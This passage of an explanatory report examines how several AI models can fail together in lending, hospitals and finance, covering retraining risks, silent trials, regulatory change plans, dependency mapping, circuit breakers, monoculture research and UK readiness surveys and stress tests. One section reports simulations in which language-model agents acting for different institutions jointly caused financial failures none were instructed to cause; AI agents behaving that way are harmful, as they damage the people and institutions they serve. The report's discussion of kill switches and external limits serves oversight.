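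The lender can still change how it uses a rented model. It can rewrite the prompt to make the model state the pay period, send weekly payslips to staff, or change the rule that acts on the model's answers. If the model gives probabilities rather than just "accept" or "decline", the lender can also recalibrate them, which requires only the model's past predictions and the actual outcomes.

Such workarounds can cause another failure. Suppose the lender multiplies every weekly wage by 4.3 to turn it into a monthly one. If the provider then fixes the reading model without telling the lender, those applicants' incomes will appear more than four times too high, and the lender will start approving loans they can't repay. The lender should tie each workaround to a model version and test it every day on cases with known answers.

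### How retraining can go wrong

The most direct danger is that the lender trains the new model on decisions from the failure window. The new model will then learn to refuse people similar to those wrongly refused. The lender should remove the decisions from that window or replace them with the corrected ones from the look-back review.

Using only repayment records avoids that problem, but those records leave out applicants the lender refused. During the payslip failure, the weekly-paid applicants who still got loans were mostly those who looked creditworthy even on a quarter of their income. A model trained on their repayments would learn about unusually high earners but not about the applicants who were wrongly refused.

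Good decisions can distort the data too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the drop, so the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on such records may remove useful signals from the model.

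A simulation based on about 130,000 intensive-care admissions suggests that the effect can be large. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the ability to recognise patients who are not at risk, after one retraining. It lost 8% to 15% when researchers built it after a kidney-injury model had been in use. When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Models that share no components can therefore spoil one another's data by influencing the same patients' care.

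Retraining several models on the same corrected data may also make their errors more alike. There is little direct evidence of this, though unrelated image models sometimes became more similar when Choi and colleagues trained them further on one task. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate of each of the lender's models from 5% to 4% but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.6. Any two models are then both wrong on 246 applications a day, up from 215, even though each model is more accurate. The lender could reduce this risk by holding back part of the corrected data from each model, or by repairing one model at a time and measuring joint errors after each change.

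### Restarting in stages

Tests on past records tend to overestimate how accurate a model will be in live use. *DEPLOYR* describes silent trials of 12 hospital models, in which the models made live predictions that didn't affect care. Their accuracy was generally several percentage points lower than on past records, possibly because some data wasn't available in time or had a different format in the live system. The researchers recommend basing the final decision to use a model on its silent trial.

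The lender can run a silent trial with little extra work, since its underwriters are already deciding all 1,000 weekly-paid applications a day. The repaired models decide the same applications, and the underwriters don't see the results. This gives 5,000 comparisons in five days.

The lender should set its criteria before it sees these results, while nobody is impatient to restart. It should limit both each model's errors and the errors all three models make together, because a repair can meet the first limit but not the second. Suppose all three models normally err together on about 2% of applications, and the lender will tolerate 3%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 3%, it should restart only if it finds no more than 125 such errors in the 5,000 comparisons, or 2.5%. As in the routine blind reviews, a second underwriter should check every case in which all three models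 contradict the first underwriter.

The models can then return for a tenth of weekly-paid applicants, then half, then all of them, while underwriters keep deciding a random sample blind. Accuracy figures become harder to interpret once the models influence events again. In the simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a model's measured accuracy fell sharply because staff acted on its warnings and prevented the predicted harm. The model hadn't changed, and an operator might have withdrawn it even though it was working. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the opposite problem, in which a harmful model looks accurate, as with the restaurants that closed because nobody would lend to them. A silent trial avoids both problems, and the blind sample can catch some later ones.

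### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

US rules for medical devices are a detailed example of how to set such criteria in advance. The maker of an AI device normally needs new permission from the FDA to change it significantly. But if the maker describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies, it can make them later without applying again.

The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes, the second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and the third weighs the benefits and risks, including how one change affects another. The maker must set the pass mark beforehand and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The maker compares the new version with both the original and the current one, so that a series of small declines doesn't go unnoticed. If the new version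 fails for a reason connected with the change, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for a serious lung disease. Some of the researchers helped to develop Fibresolve. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung function. The plan required that its rates of correctly detecting and correctly ruling out the disease each be no more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. On the same 300 patients, version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of patients without it, compared with 86.6%. It passed comfortably, though a 10-point margin is generous.

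Version 1 remains available for patients without a lung-function result, which is a sensible fallback for missing data. However, it is a poor safeguard against wrong answers from version 2 because it is a component of version 2. The published figures imply that version 1 was also wrong about 70 of the 72 patients version 2 got wrong.

These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The current guidance dates from August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an approved plan doesn't let a device learn freely or let its maker swap in any new model. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI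 under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

The main gap for coordinated failures is that the tests compare a device only with its own earlier versions. A hospital that uses products from three makers would therefore have to measure their joint errors itself. When reference answers may contain mistakes, the FDA asks whether those mistakes are independent of the device's or tend to occur on the same cases. Every operator should ask this too, because underwriters who miss the same problems as the models would pass a faulty repair.

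### Who can audit the work

An operator that reviews its own decisions has reasons to find few errors, and a provider has reasons to blame the operator. In Michigan, the benefits agency did most of the reviewing. The state auditor had already found that the agency hadn't properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). By the agency's count, only about 7% of the fraud cases from the failure window went through an appeal. An operator that judged the system by the number of complaints would therefore have thought it was working fairly well.

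A bank could have an outside audit firm review its decisions, and a hospital could ask clinicians from another hospital to re-examine a sample. These reviewers would need the saved model versions, the original documents and the right to choose which cases to examine. They should avoid rechecking decisions with an AI model built on the same base as the failed ones. University researchers can compare commercial models without the makers' cooperation, as Toups and colleagues did, but they need operators' records to find the people affected. If several lenders have used the same faulty model, only a regulator is likely to have the power to collect all their records.

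## What is known about preventing coordinated failures

No trials appear to have compared operators that took steps against coordinated AI failures with operators that didn't. The case for each preventive measure rests on arithmetic, simulations and the experience of older industries, so an operator deciding whether to adopt one can be fairly certain of its cost but less certain of its benefit.

### Mapping what the models share

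The cheapest measure is to find out what the models have in common. The lender would record each model's base model and version, training data sources, live data feeds, and the cloud company and site it runs on. It would then work out, for each component, which models would stop or go wrong if that component failed.

The map needs more detail than company names. On 20 October 2026, a power problem in a single Google Cloud zone in London disrupted several banks at once. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) lists customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among those reporting problems. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) notes that Monzo, another bank, had built a completely separate backup bank for such an event.

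The map should also include backups. When the 2011 tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, some of the emergency diesel generators stayed dry but were useless because seawater had flooded the electrical panels that distributed their power.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) maps the links from AI vendors to banks and to the banks' exposures and customers, then uses the map to simulate an attack on one vendor. A single lender can't draw such a map because it doesn't know which vendors its rivals use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms can neither see this kind of shared dependency nor fix it with their own controls.

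Drawing the map takes mostly staff time, but providers may refuse to disclose their base models or training data, and any update can make an entry out of date. A map also shows only known connections, so it would not have revealed why the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues tested gave nearly identical wrong answers.

### Choosing models by the errors they share

The lender therefore has to measure how its models behave together. Suppose the reading model is wrong on 5% of applications and the lender is choosing between two checking models. The first is wrong on 4% of applications but repeats 60% of the reading model's mistakes. The second is wrong on 7% of applications but repeats only 25% of the reading model's mistakes.

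The more accurate checker would miss 300 of the reading model's mistakes a day, while the less accurate but more independent one would miss only 125. But the more independent checker would also disagree with the reading model on 950 applications a day, compared with 300 for the more accurate one. Reviewing the 650 extra files would occupy about eight underwriters.

Some differences between models do more than others to stop them all rejecting the same people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) compared sets of almost equally accurate models that choose who gets a scarce resource. In one setting, there was room for 25% of people and 32% qualified, so any single model had to reject at least 22% of those who qualified. When the models differed only in the order of their training data, every model rejected the same 29% of qualified people, on average. When they used different sets of facts about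 each person, that share fell to 10%. A lender whose model reads payslips would probably gain more from checking its decisions with a model that reads bank transactions than with a second model that reads the same payslips.

Buying the newest models is unlikely to help. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, somewhat more applicants got no interviews when every firm used one of the latest language models than when firms picked models at random.

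### Staggering updates

Long Finance's *Who Pays For IT Outages?* attributes nearly half of the outages that UK banks reported over two years to failed upgrades. If the lender updates its models one at a time and leaves at least one unchanged, a bad update cannot affect all of them at once, and staff can compare the new version with the unchanged model.

Airlines learned from maintenance that one repeated mistake can disable every engine on a plane. In May 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet during the same overnight service. All three engines stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew restarted one and landed. US rules for twin-engine planes on routes far from airports now limit when the same mechanic can do the same job on both engines in one visit.

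The lender can also introduce an update to a single model gradually. Suppose it sends only 500 of its 10,000 daily applications to a new version of the reading model, and that version mistakes weekly wages for monthly ones. The lender would normally refuse about 150 of those 500, with a standard deviation of 10. The fault adds about 35 refusals, which is enough to stand out on the first day. By then the lender has misjudged about 35 people, compared with about 700 if the new version had read every application.

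A short trial will miss faults that appear only later, for example when interest rates change. The US bank outages of November 2026 may have come from rushed patches, but a bank that waited weeks to install them would have left known security flaws open. A reasonable compromise is to install security patches quickly on a small share of traffic and delay changes that only improve performance. A lender that rents its model needs a contract that lets it stay on an old version for a while.

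### Backups of a different kind

A second copy of a system protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake that both copies contain, as NATS found in 2023. The UK's main settlement system, through which banks pay one another, has hardware at two sites, but a poorly managed software update stopped it for nine hours in 2014, according to Moneyness (2023), a blog on payments.

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long built backups that differ from the main system. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, the main protection system runs on computers, but a second system made of simple magnetic circuits, with no software, can also shut down the reactor. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer with different processors. In each kind, one program controls the aircraft and a separately written program checks the results.

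Boeing considered having three teams write separate versions of the 777's flight-control program, but the teams needed so much clarification from the same Boeing engineers that their work would not have been independent. The aircraft instead runs one program on three kinds of processor. This protects against a faulty chip but not a mistake in the program, so Boeing had to check the program very thoroughly.

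Neither approach has a proven advantage in flight, because serious failures are too rare to compare. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separate programs alone protect less well than engineers once hoped. Sizewell's approach is probably the most useful for an operator of AI models, because a backup that works on a simpler principle is less likely to share the main system's flaws. The lender's backup could be the published rule it keeps for small loans.

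### Limiting automated actions

The measures so far make joint errors less likely. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a model fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm, and argues that most risk frameworks neglect the second. Limits on automated actions reduce the chance that a failure leads to harm, even if nobody knows what will go wrong.

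*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a list of the actions an AI system may take, with limits enforced outside the model so that a fault in the model cannot remove them. The lender could use a small conventional program to hold any automatic loan above $20,000 and to pause automatic approvals once the day's lending reaches twice its usual total. Such caps on approvals protect the lender and people who could not repay, while a cap on refusals, as in the earlier payslip example, protects applicants.

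A limit that suits ordinary errors may be too loose for a coordinated failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), by Federal Reserve researchers giving their own views, simulates a group of AI agents that can move money. In the simulation, when an attack reaches the group, the recoverable share of a loss falls from 85% to 25% and the damage spreads 2.5 times as far, so the unrecovered loss from each bad action is 12.5 times as large as usual. The researchers chose these figures for illustration, but it is plausible that money is harder to recover when many transfers go wrong at once.

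One precedent is the circuit breaker, a rule that stock exchanges have long used to halt trading automatically after a sharp price move. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall in one major futures contract ended when an automatic rule paused trading in it for five seconds and buyers returned. The pause didn't cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling for several more minutes. Similarly, limiting one AI model may do little if others can continue the same harmful action.

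Halts can also make things worse. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days. The breakers had ended trading early on two of those days. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in a policy note based on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, suggest that authorities may need circuit breakers for AI trading that cover more markets and act more often. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes similar work in the UK. These are proposals, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) comes closest to testing such measures. It found that automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the models removed the crash effects in a simulated market of AI traders. Real traders could move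 to another market or change their behaviour before a halt, as they may have done in China.

### Keeping a share of cases with people

The lender could permanently give underwriters a random 2% of applications, or 200 a day, to decide without seeing the models' answers. At six minutes each, this would take two or three people, and it would keep them in practice on ordinary applications. The models can decide the same applications in the background, so the lender can keep measuring how often they are wrong together. If all three models are wrong together on 2% of applications, the lender could estimate that rate to within about 0.35 percentage points from a month's 6,000 applications, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 3%.

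The underwriters' decisions take effect, unlike those made in a review after the fact. They will lend to some people the models would have refused, so the lender finds out whether those people repay. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*: if everyone follows one system that always picks what currently looks best, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another chance. They cite research suggesting the system can still learn enough if some people don't strictly follow its recommendations.

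The downside depends on whether people or models make better decisions. The lender's underwriters make fewer mistakes than any of its models, so the 2% get better decisions and the lender's only cost is wages. Where a model is more accurate than people, some patients or customers would get a worse decision for the sake of everyone else's safety. A hospital could avoid most of these worse decisions by having staff decide first and then look at the model's answer before they act.

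The share has to be random. If managers send people only difficult files, the results say little about the models' normal work.

### Randomising close decisions

When several firms use the same model, an applicant just below the cut-off is rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found signs of this in data from pymetrics, which supplies hiring models. Applicants who submitted 2 to 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same outcome every time than the study's baseline predicted.

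Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that decision-makers should often use a lottery to allocate something scarce, such as a job. They reason that people with a claim to it should have some chance of getting it even if they rank slightly too low, and that choosing the same people everywhere stops decision-makers from learning about the rest.

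If five lenders share a model and each flips a coin to decide on applicants in a narrow band around the cut-off, every applicant in the band has a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Without the coin flips, all five lenders would refuse applicants just below the cut-off and accept those just above it. If the band contains equal numbers on each side, the lenders make about as many loans as before, and they lose little because the applicants' estimated risks are nearly equal. Each lender must flip its own coin, because with a shared one all five would again refuse the same applicants.

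Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires such lotteries when some candidates deserve a job more than others. This objection is weaker when the model can hardly distinguish between the candidates. Public acceptance may be the larger obstacle. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites a study that found users were strongly averse to any randomness in automated decisions.

Lotteries also don't help people whom a flaw places far from the cutoff. An applicant whose file shows only a quarter of their true income would usually fall well below the range where the lottery applies.

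### What simulations of AI in finance add

Several groups have put AI models into artificial markets to see when they destabilise one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike. Prices improved when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but when they all received the same misinformation, they failed to correct one another and the market did worse. This suggests that diverse models also need diverse sources of information.

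In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), language models acted for different customers or institutions in one financial system. Each protected its own side, and together they repeatedly caused failures that none had instructions to cause. This happened across model families, so switching to another family would not have solved it. Credible commitments between the agents could move the system back towards stability, much as a bank run becomes less likely if depositors can rely on one another not to withdraw their money.

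The type of AI may also matter. The ECB, the eurozone's central bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Some were language models and others were simpler programs that learn by trial and error. The ECB concluded that stability may depend as much on which type of AI investors use as on the state of the economy.

In the Federal Reserve researchers' model, only preventing the original trigger or reducing the common exposure lowered the minimum level of risk. Dividing the system into segments, using diverse models and installing circuit breakers did not. The result depends on their assumptions, but it is a good reason not to treat circuit breakers as a substitute for removing a shared component.

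Operators can't use any of these simulations to estimate how likely a crisis is, since researchers choose the rules and the shocks. The simulations are most useful for showing which safeguards fail even in a simple world. The Bank of England is doing similar work. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that its tests will focus on herding, in which many AI systems make the same move.

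### One good model or many different ones

There is still basic disagreement about whether diversity is worth having when it means using less accurate models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a more accurate model can make decisions worse overall, even when nothing unusual happens.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list that may be mistaken. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it may find a good candidate whom the first overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some more accurate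 shared ranking that each firm would rationally choose but that leaves both worse off than if both had used their own.

Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm, and that a private ranking puts the best one first 57% of the time and a shared ranking 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings, each firm gets 1.236 points on average if both use the shared ranking. If only one firm went back to its private ranking, it would get 1.229, so neither does. But if both went back, each would get 1.241.

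The loss here is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large it could get. When firms choose their sources of advice rationally, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms. The proof assumes that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely to rank them correctly than not. A model that systematically ranks good weekly-paid applicants below worse ones breaks this assumption. The guarantee weakens as such bias grows and disappears for arbitrarily bad rankings, so it is least reassuring in a coordinated failure.

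Hedden and Raghavan go further in defending shared models. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one no matter how many models the firms use. They also think that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one model than in many. In their simulations of firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, separate models beat a single model of the same accuracy, but one shared score that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. They acknowledge that building such a pooled model may not be practical.

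#### Five lenders, one model or five

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to the same five lenders. If the lenders share one model that wrongly refuses 3% of them, 300 people are refused everywhere. If each lender instead has its own model that wrongly refuses 5%, and the models' errors are independent, each person's chance of being refused by all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. But the number of wrong refusals rises from 1,500 to 2,500, and about 2,260 people get at least one.

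Correlated errors shrink the benefit. The earlier chapter on probability gave two explanations for an error correlation of 0.4: a common shock that hits every model, and a group of hard cases. The table adds both, along with a pooled system in which all five lenders follow a majority vote of the five models.

| Arrangement | People wrongly refused by all five lenders | Wrong refusals in total |
|---|---|---|
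| One shared model, 3% errors | 300 | 1,500 |
| Five separate models, independent errors | 0 | 2,500 |
| Five separate models, common shock | 206 | 2,500 |
| Five separate models, hard cases | 17 | 2,500 |
| Pooled vote, independent errors | 12 | 58 |
| Pooled vote, common shock | 209 | about 1,040 |
| Pooled vote, hard cases | 431 | about 2,150 |

Under a common shock, five separate models exclude as many people as the shared model once the correlation reaches about 0.59, and they make far more mistakes. With hard cases, this happens only at about 0.87. Pooling works very well when errors are independent, but with hard cases it excludes more people than any other arrangement here, because most of the models often make the same mistake and every lender follows the majority. A pooled system can also go down for all five lenders at once.

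Hedden and Raghavan would object that the separate lenders in this example make more loans to these people. They would be right, and if the lenders had a fixed amount to lend, other borrowers would get less. The objection is strongest when supply is fixed, as with hospital beds, and weaker for lenders that can raise more money when they find good borrowers.

Whether to use separate models should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Separate models suit decisions where a person needs only one acceptance and a single refusal does little harm, as with most loans and jobs. They also suit services that must never all stop at once, such as payments, even if each model is slightly less accurate.

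Using the best single model and monitoring it closely suits decisions in which each error causes harm by itself, such as the dose of a drug, because no other hospital checks the patient's dose. It can also protect people from wrong approvals. If the same error rates apply to applicants who can't afford a loan, 3% of them can get one when lenders share a model, but about 23% can when five lenders use independent models, because only one lender has to make a mistake.

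## What surveys, exercises and rules show about readiness

Operators' readiness is easiest to judge in British finance, because the Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years. They published the latest results in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October 2026. The survey received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

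### What financial firms report

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms it covered used AI agents to support decisions. In 46% of firms, agents could also act within predefined rules. In 22%, they had more freedom but needed a person's approval for certain actions, and in 2% they could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for any one sensitive task, such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

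The imaginary lender, whose models send out unanimous decisions without human review, therefore gives its models more autonomy than most firms do. But these figures cover only agents, and a bank may already automate many loan decisions with a conventional scoring model. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figures from the two surveys can't show whether autonomy has changed, because the earlier figure is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of firms.

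UK financial firms are relying more on outside suppliers for AI, especially for the systems they rate as most important. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that suppliers provided 53% of these systems, up from 35% in 2024. Firms also reported more of these systems in total, so the number from suppliers must have risen by more than 50%. Part of that increase comes from the larger sample, since only 118 firms answered the earlier survey.

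The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers. If the lender's two AI suppliers each picked a provider at random in these proportions, they would pick the same one at least 21% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the survey covers financial firms' own cloud contracts, not their suppliers'.

Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they built, compared with 24% for suppliers' systems, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A supplier can vouch for its own model, but it usually doesn't know which other models the firm uses, so it can't say whether those models make the same mistakes as its own.

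The weakest results concern detection. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A firm without monitoring would probably learn of a silent failure only from complaints or from outcomes that appear later. These figures are self-reported and may overstate what firms do.

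There is less evidence on whether firms have tested their plans for an AI failure. In its response to the Bank's July financial stability report, KPMG (2026) said more than nine in ten banking executives thought their firms could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. Yet around half had run only one test of such a scenario, and more than a quarter had run none. At least 15% must therefore have been confident without having run a test. KPMG sells advice on such problems, so it has an interest in finding banks unprepared, but the gap between confidence and testing is large enough to take seriously.

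### What hospitals report

The closest comparable hospital survey is American and somewhat older. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals used models from their electronic health record supplier.

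A flaw in one of these companies' models could therefore affect many hospitals at once, as the surge in sepsis alerts did in 2020. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local patients and 44% had checked for bias. A local check would show whether a model suits a hospital's patients, but a single check before use can't detect a later change.

### What insurers and their clients expect

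*The AI resilience challenge*, a study by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen, covers more industries but is based on opinion. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, between July and September 2026. The study is useful for showing how insurers think about joint failures, but it doesn't count failures or estimate how likely they are.

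It sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. At the lender, a single mispriced loan would probably belong in the first zone, where losses are limited and existing insurance can in principle cover them. A cloud outage would belong in the second, where one identifiable cause affects many companies. The third covers errors that are hard to understand and have unclear liability, such as three models from different makers all refusing the same freelance nurse. The fourth covers systemic losses whose causes and size hardly anyone could determine in advance.

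Zurich advises companies to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, make named people accountable and limit what AI systems may do. It also advises them to test whether they can override the AI, switch to an alternative and keep critical work going. The advice is sensible, and most of it matches the experience of older industries. But as an insurer, Zurich would benefit if its customers had fewer losses. It would also benefit if governments shared the largest losses, which the study suggests may be necessary.

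An insurer sees claims from many companies, which gives it one advantage over its customers. Zurich thinks patterns of correlated failure could show up in claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits. These patterns would be easier to spot for losses that companies notice than for wrong refusals, which seldom lead to complaints.

The study also treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. Cueto cites a Reuters report that in August insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. This is only mildly reassuring, because insurers would have no reason to react to failures that had not led to claims.

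### Exercises that look for herding

Project Logos comes closest to testing a coordinated failure in which no system malfunctions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project simulates a financial market in which AI agents based on language models manage portfolios (BIS, 2026). Central banks worry that if many firms use the same language models, those models will make similar decisions.

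In the BIS's *Project Logos*, researchers plan to compare these language-model agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules. If both kinds sell together after bad news, the cause may be the design of the market, but if only the language-model agents do, the cause is more likely to lie in the models. They then want to identify what makes the agents behave alike, see whether this similarity makes a crisis worse, and try ways of changing it.

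In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described some possible remedies. They include giving agents goals that take account of public policy, and market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). Simulations can show whether such remedies work under the researchers' assumptions, but they will reveal little about decisions on loans or hospital beds, where no market price moves to show that many models have made the same choice.

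The Bank may also study AI in its next system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise in which banks, insurers and investment funds work through a shock over several rounds and learn how the others have reacted. This format could capture a crisis like August 2007, when each fund's reasonable decision to sell hurt the others. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank had not chosen the topic by October. The current exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests exposure to AI as an investment, not the reliability of AI models.

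### Exercises that rehearse attacks and outages

Most other exercises start with something visibly going wrong. In October 2026, a group of British financial firms and authorities simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December, financial authorities are due to rehearse coordinating during several simultaneous cyber incidents involving the most advanced AI. The Bank will include such AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how firms respond to serious incidents and restore their services.

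In another programme, CBEST, testers imitate real attackers on a firm's live systems to see whether the firm detects and stops them, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Bank of England is updating CBEST because AI has made attackers more capable.

| Exercise | What goes wrong | Does it cover silent errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Logos, under way | AI agents may buy and sell together | Partly, because the agents keep working normally |
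| Next system-wide scenario, topic undecided | Possibly market turmoil caused by AI | It depends on the scenario |
| Cloud simulation, October 2026 | A cloud provider's service is disrupted | No |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Several cyber incidents happen at once | No |
| Resilience stress test, 2027 | Advanced AI contributes to cyber incidents and disruption | Not in the plans announced so far |
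| CBEST, continuing | Testers attack live systems | No, although an attacker could cause such errors |

The emphasis on cyberattacks is understandable. In the October survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within three years. Cyberattack exercises also prepare firms for some of what they would need to do in a silent failure, such as reaching the right manager at night or working without a supplier.

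But these exercises skip the hardest part, which is noticing that something is wrong. A rehearsal for silent failure would have to leave every system running, put wrong answers into a test copy of the decision process and measure how long staff took to notice. Some recovery plans also wouldn't fix this kind of failure. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. Either would help after an attack, but a lender that rebuilt its systems perfectly and reconnected the same faulty reading model would soon refuse the same people again.

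No hospital or transport operator appears to have publicly reported a rehearsal for several AI models being wrong at once. The hospital that tested an emergency ordering system during night-time maintenance was preparing for a software outage, and its staff knew the software was off.

### Was the Bank waiting to see?

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would let regulators oversee them directly.

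The Bank rejected the description in April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed the industry consortium and the Bank's surveys, meetings with firms, principles for managing model risk and plans for simulations. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. She also said firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly.

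The committee was right that much of this was preparation. When Breeden replied, the Treasury had not designated any providers, although the rules for them had taken effect more than a year earlier, and the Bank had not yet run a stress test specifically about AI. The survey later in the year found that few firms gave agents much autonomy, which fits Breeden's judgement that advanced AI did not yet threaten the whole system. Its findings on suppliers are less reassuring, because they already provided more than half of the most important AI systems.

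Since then, the Treasury has designated four providers, and the Bank has announced that its 2027 test will include AI. Breeden said in June that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had said for years that existing rules were enough. None of these steps yet deals with models that keep working but give wrong answers.

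### Rules on detecting and stopping a failure

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for operators. They apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting emergency patients, deciding on public benefits and screening job applicants. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from August of that year to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

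Once the rules apply, the maker of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs after sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The operator must follow the maker's instructions for monitoring and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These people must be able to override or stop the system, and they are also meant to be aware of automation bias. The law doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so it conflicts less with Breeden's view of human oversight than it may seem to.

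If the operator has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay. The lender would have a legal reason to stop its reading model if, for example, the misread payslips led to illegal discrimination. But these duties apply to one system at a time, so if each of the lender's three models met its maker's standard, no one would have to measure how often all three were wrong together.

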